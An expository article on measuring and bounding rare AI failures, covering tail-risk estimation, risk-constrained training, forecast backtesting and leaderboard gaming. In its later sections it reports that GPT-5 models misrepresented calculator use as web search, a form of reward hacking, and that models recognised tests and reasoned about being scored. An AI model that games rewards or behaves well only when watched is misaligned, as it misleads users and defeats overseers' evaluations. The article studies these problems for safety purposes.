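Reweighting matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, which made it practical to test how much the wording of a request matters. Another model reworded each of 309 requests in 25 ordinary ways without changing the meaning. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

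The researchers could still predict the worst case over many wordings. They used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to accurately forecast the highest probability among the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had wordings in both groups, and the forecasts were not tested on new kinds of requests.

### Lower bounds without sampling error

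An estimate from reweighted sampling can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. A program can therefore search for different harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound because any harmful answers the program missed could only add to the total. The bound holds however the program searches, and it needs no confidence level.

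The resulting lower bounds were often tiny. The highest in the main tables was 1.3 in a million, and the bound for another prompt was less than one in 10³³. For the prompt and settings that gave the highest bound, sampling an equal amount of text produced no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 10%. The true probability could therefore be anywhere between 1.3 in a million and 10%, which is about 75,000 times higher.

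A lower bound can prove that a model is not safe enough, for instance to meet a developer's promise of fewer than one harmful answer in ten million. It cannot prove that the model is safe, since a low bound may only mean that the search found little. The certainty also depends on how answers are judged harmful. In several experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. The bound was then exact for the probability of those words, which can also appear in harmless answers.

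### Closed models

Reweighted sampling and the lower bounds of Nazeri and colleagues require access to a model's internal workings or probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only prompts and answers to measure how often a model's answer runs to at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or repeats itself almost completely. A program can detect both failures without a judge, but they waste computing power rather than cause direct harm.

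The method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce more than 20,000 tokens, it started with 1,000 random prompts, of which 10% produced at least 878 tokens. It then generated variations on that 10% that also passed 878 tokens, and 10% of this new set reached 1,719. After another step, 10% reached 8,118, and 33.5% of the final set passed 20,000. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one answer that long. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

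These figures depend heavily on the source of the prompts. The researchers built prompts from 40 random tokens, using a particular language model's vocabulary to determine which tokens were likely. When they changed that model, some estimates moved by up to two orders of magnitude. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts based on another model's. Eshra and colleagues say such numbers can be used to compare models on the same prompts but do not estimate how often the failures occur in actual use.

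They compared their method with plain sampling in four cases where the failure was common enough for both to work, and the average estimates agreed. They did not check the accuracy of estimates for much rarer events, where plain sampling is least useful.

### Training with a limit on the tail

The same risk measures can guide training. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train a policy to maximise reward while keeping the probability that its total cost C exceeds a limit ℓ below ε, which constrains the value at risk of C. Counting the runs that exceed ℓ is an unreliable way to enforce this constraint when ε is small. If ε is 1%, a policy that exceeds ℓ with probability exactly ε has a 37% chance of never doing so in a batch of 100 runs. Expected shortfall has a similar problem, since its estimate would depend on the single worst run.

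Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all the runs. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, guarantees that the limit holds if

μ + σ × √(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

For ε = 1%, the multiplier on σ is 9.95, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. Their ratio is 4.28, the same worst-case factor that Mercadier and Strobel calculated for banks.

The stricter condition also makes it harder for a policy with large losses beyond the percentile to meet the limit. Suppose a policy's loss is zero 99.1% of the time and 1,000 otherwise. Its 99% value at risk is 0, which satisfies any limit. Canary's formula gives 949, and about ten times as much if the rare loss is 10,000. But this works only if the training runs include the rare loss. A batch of 100 runs has a 40% chance of missing it, and the estimated standard deviation is then zero.

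In Tangri and Calliess's three simulated environments, Canary was the only method that reliably stayed within the limit during training, but it also rejects some acceptable policies. Tangri and Calliess derive a bound on how far a training step can violate the stricter condition, but no step is guaranteed to produce a policy that satisfies the value-at-risk limit itself.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies expected shortfall, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, to language models. Earlier researchers had trained a separate model for each level of caution. Liu and colleagues train one model on many levels, so that a user can set that share at 5% of answers in a medical setting and 50% in casual conversation. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as models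 trained for one level each.

The method uses a learned reward model to identify the worst answers, so training cannot reduce harms that this model fails to detect. It also computes expected shortfall separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose every answer to 1% of prompts has a loss of 100 and all other answers have a loss of 0. The average is then 1, but the 95% expected shortfall over all answers together is 20. Training on the average protects users from occasional bad answers to ordinary prompts, but it gives much less weight than the overall figure would to rare prompts that the AI system always handles badly.

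## 2020 to 2026: checking AI performance bounds and gaming them

A bank learns within a day whether its loss exceeded its value at risk. Researchers who bound policy loss can usually check their bounds only in simulation, where they choose the true reward function themselves. Brown and Niekum counted how often their bounds held in random grid worlds, and Trinh and colleagues counted how often a robot stopped asking for demonstrations too early. Such tests can include as many cases as a computer can run, but the simulated people make only the mistakes the researchers thought of.

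The 11 people who taught Trinh and colleagues' robot rated its behaviour, but their ratings did not measure its policy loss. There seems to be no public comparison of bounds on policy loss with the later losses of deployed systems, like the one Berkowitz and O'Brien made for six banks. Developers of language models have come closest, by forecasting how often a model will misbehave.

### Forecasts checked after release

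Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecast and observed rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. A second model, the grader, counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, the same grader examined its real conversations.

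According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by at least that factor, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

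For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later observed 35.2, 21 times as many. A safety factor of three, like the Basel Committee's, would have raised the forecast only to 5.1.

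To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own real conversations, so any difference from the observed rates had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. They concluded that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict users.

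These results fall short of a bank's backtest in several ways. Williams and colleagues fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated their method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for two earlier models retrospectively. They also forecast a rate for each category without giving an upper limit, so coverage cannot be measured. Even with 95% limits, the 60 forecasts for three models would be weaker evidence than 60 independent cases, because one fault in the simulation can affect all 20 categories.

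Using one grader for both counts hides another kind of error. If the grader never recognises some form of deception, the forecast and the observed rate are both zero, and the forecast looks perfect. OpenAI also says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) shows how easily a record of checking forecasts against results can be interrupted. It contains new forecasts, including 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 answers. But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since making the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly compare them with the actual results. OpenAI promised to prioritize such comparisons for later models.

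### What a record for policy loss would need

For each case, designers would have to record the bound, its probability level and the policy version before deployment. Someone who did not compute the bound would then have to estimate the true loss, in units comparable across cases. The record would have to include policies the designers withdrew and mark cases that rely on the same demonstrations or the same model of human behaviour, because those cases can fail together.

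The true loss is the hardest entry, because it depends on what the best policy would have achieved. However, any better policy that someone finds gives a minimum:

loss(π, R) ≥ V(rival, R) − V(π, R)

A rival policy that beats the AI's policy by more than the bound disproves the bound, because the best policy does at least as well as the rival. Suppose the household robot's bound is 5, and the owner's judgements of recorded runs imply that carrying fewer plates would be worth 12 more. The loss is then at least 12, so the bound has failed. If nobody finds a policy that is better by more than 5, the bound may have held, or the search may have been too narrow.

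Checks after deployment can therefore prove that a bound failed, but they will miss some failures. If the search finds only half of them, the designers need to find no failures in 598 homes, rather than 299, to support the claim that the bound fails in fewer than 1% of homes.

Developers could start the record of forecasts before a full release. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers draw test questions from past use or small trial releases, and update their forecasts as evidence arrives. Updating makes the forecasts more useful, but the earlier ones should stay in the record. Otherwise, it would contain only forecasts that already took the outcomes into account.

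### Choosing the policy with the best bound

If designers deploy whichever policy has the lowest bound, a 95% bound fails more than 5% of the time, because luck makes some policies look better than they are, as with the 100 identical policies tested in a simulator.

Suppose 20 policies all have a true average loss of 10. The designers test each in separate runs, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. For a single policy, the estimate plus 1.64 is a valid 95% upper bound. But the lowest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87 below the true loss.

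| Method | Average reported bound | Chance that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bound for each policy, pick the lowest | 9.78 | 36% |
| Bounds valid for all 20 policies at once, pick the lowest | 10.93 | 95% |
| Pick the lowest estimate, then test that policy in new runs | 11.64 | 95% |

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, developed the method in the second row for choices such as how to divide a budget among social programmes. They work with welfare, where higher is better. For losses, their rule picks the policy with the lowest value of

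estimated loss + k × standard error

The number k is large enough that, with 95% probability, no policy's true loss is more than k standard errors above its estimate. The bounds then hold for all the policies together, including whichever one the designers choose. For 20 independent estimates k is 2.80, and for a million it is only about 5.3. k is smaller if the errors are correlated, as they would be if the designers tested every policy in the same simulated kitchens.

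The rule also favours policies that the designers have measured well. With k at 2.80, a policy with an estimated loss of 9 and a standard error of 2 has a bound of 14.6. Another with an estimated loss of 10 and a standard error of 0.5 has a bound of 11.4, so the rule selects it despite the higher estimated loss.

New runs give the higher bound in the table because all 20 policies are equally good. If one were clearly better than the rest, new runs would give a bound only 1.64 above its true loss on average, compared with 2.80 for the other method. New runs also work when nobody knows how many policies the designers tried. But they count as new only once, because designers who dislike the result and test another policy on the same cases are selecting again.

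If a posterior is right, value at risk calculated from it needs no correction for choosing among policies, apart from one for the limited number of draws. Given the evidence, each policy's loss has a 95% probability of staying within its value at risk, and choosing among the policies does not change the evidence.

Selecting policies by their bounds does harm when the posterior is wrong, because the search favours policies whose losses the posterior understates. Suppose the posterior is accurate for 19 of 20 equally good policies but greatly understates the losses of the other. A program that minimises the bound will almost always choose that one. The designers would need new evidence from owners to discover the error.

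### Gaming by developers

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from the same luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this practice at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions privately and choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March, and the researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

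To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

A gap of 17 points between identical copies is unsurprising if each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so some of a company's gain from private testing comes from choosing a better model. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they do not know how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

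Developers can also train on material from the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising this share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. The experiment measures how much a company could gain from such training, not whether any company did it deliberately. The researchers estimate that access to the data was uneven, with Google and OpenAI each having received about a fifth of it and 83 models with openly available weights having received 30% between them.

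"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. If readers knew that a score was the best of 27, they could correct for selection. Bank regulators faced a similar problem when a bank short of capital could pick a lenient risk model, but the regulators at least knew which bank had an incentive to do so.

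### Gaming by the trained system

A trained system can exploit a score without help from its developers. Bayesian REX flagged an idle Beam Rider policy, but researchers had written that policy by hand to test for such exploitation. Calculator hacking, by contrast, appeared in a commercial product. Williams and colleagues classify it as reward hacking, and it was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 models they studied. It emerged in GPT-5.1, and they found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. This is limited evidence that the search would find other misaligned behaviours, because it is a single success with a fairly common one.

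Language models can often tell a test from real use, so they could perform well only when tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the records from real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a standard name.

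To see whether recognising a test also changes behaviour, the researchers examined the written reasoning that GPT-5.2 produces before it answers. In two groups of alignment tests, 62% and 76% of the samples contained reasoning about how someone was overseeing or scoring the model, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The grader also judged such reasoning to have influenced the model's behaviour more often in these tests than in simulated conversations. This is evidence that recognising a test can distort its results, though it does not measure by how much.

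Test recognition could greatly weaken a bound. If 3,000 test answers contain no harmful one, the rate of harmful answers is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if the model recognises 95% of the tests and never gives a harmful answer when it does, only the other 150 answers are informative, and the bound rises to 2%. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Banks had no equivalent problem, since market prices do not depend on whether a supervisor is counting exceptions.

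Tests built from real conversations reduce this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real use. Agents that act through software tools are harder to test this way, because an unreleased model could cause real damage on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other records.

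Monitoring after release does not have to imitate real use, but it often relies on the model's written reasoning too. OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but it also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who checks the figures

OpenAI chooses which kinds of misbehaviour to forecast, which grader counts them and which conversations to sample. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing this work. In one arrangement it describes, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

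They also object that most published assessments measure what an AI system can do, such as how well it finds security flaws. A risk estimate also requires setting out how an attacker would use the ability, how likely each step is and how much harm would follow. The five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, use such estimates alongside firm guarantees against the worst events. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for AI because they don't fully understand how their systems work.

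An outside auditor with only public data could make a rough check, but would do better with the developer's records. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data.

#### Validation in the style of a bank

In banks, staff who did not build a model are supposed to challenge it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, say that these reviewers need the skill to spot a model's faults, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. JPMorgan's review group lacked that influence in the London Whale case.

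Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, draw on the UK's principles for bank models, which include independent validation, to assess an AI system that inspects X-ray images of welds. The system correctly identified all 60 test images of one serious defect. Under the researchers' prior, the average chance that it would pass a weld with this defect as sound is still 1 in 64. They assume a resulting failure would cost about £97,500 on average, so the expected cost is about £1,500, compared with £350 for a manual inspection. A perfect record in 60 cases was therefore not enough to justify relying on the system alone for such welds. The researchers could calculate this because they knew the true condition of each weld, but a person's true reward function is rarely known.

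American regulators have been cautious about extending the banks' rules to newer AI. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow the new guidance, and that it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are novel and changing quickly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still cover these systems. The regulators also plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

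Validation relies on a model staying the same between reviews. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that this assumption fails for agents that keep learning after approval. If the household robot updated its policy every night, its designers would need a new bound after each update. Of the finance professionals who chose to answer Aldridge and Krawciw's LinkedIn poll, 88% reported having no working system for governing AI agents, though these respondents may not be typical.

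#### Insurance

An insurer has a reason to check a developer's figures because its own money is at stake. But the company that operates an AI agent has a reason to make the agent look safer than it is. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies contracts that charge the operator for each risky action, and lists five ways to game them.

One way to game a risk charge is to split a large exposure among several accounts. If the charge is the square of the exposure, the charge on an exposure of 10 is 100, but the total charge on two accounts with 5 each is only 25 + 25 = 50. Chen's contract adds up all exposures under common control before calculating the charge, so splitting doesn't reduce it.

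An operator can also game such a contract by using an unreliable model. If an agent's instruction contains a formatting error, the software rejects it, so no risky action takes place. Under a simple contract, this would count as safe and the operator would be charged nothing. In one of Chen's tests, about 36% of the instructions from the model Kimi K2.5 were invalid. Suppose a successful action is worth 6 to the operator and carries a charge of 10, while a failed one wastes time worth 1. The operator then loses 4 on each success and only 1 on each failure, so it is better off when actions fail. A fee of at least 3 per failure removes this advantage.

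Operators could also insure one model and run another, so the contract sets penalties to deter this. Chen proves that these terms remove the incentive to cheat in all five ways if the insurer can observe who controls each account and which model is running. Chen stresses that an operator who reports honestly can still run a dangerous system. The insurer also has to estimate the risk to set the charges, so the contract does not replace a tested bound.

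#### How far the comparison with banks holds

Nagaraj and Lee think much of banks' practice carries over to AI. Developers can keep a register of their systems, have independent staff attack them, monitor them in use and work backwards from a disaster to the conditions that would cause it. None of this requires AI losses to resemble trading losses. The case is stronger because the failures are familiar from banking. Fixed methods and full disclosure would address problems like the break in OpenAI's record of forecasts and Meta's 27 private versions in either field.

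Their main objection to the analogy concerns capital. A bank that underestimates its risk can pay for the loss from its reserves, because both are in money. Harm from an AI agent may have no agreed price, and some of it, such as the release of private data, is permanent. They prove that if reviewers cannot intercept an action in time, monitoring and the ability to undo actions cannot keep irreversible harm within an acceptable limit, and only preventing the action can. They also note that past failure rates are a weaker guide for AI systems than for loans, because attackers adapt to a system's defences and a system may behave differently under test.

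The objection is weaker for harm that money can repair. If the household robot stains a rug, its maker can pay for a new one, and a reserve based on expected shortfall would work much like a bank's capital. But if the robot could also unlock the front door for a stranger, the designers would do better to remove its access to the lock than to include the possible loss in a percentile.
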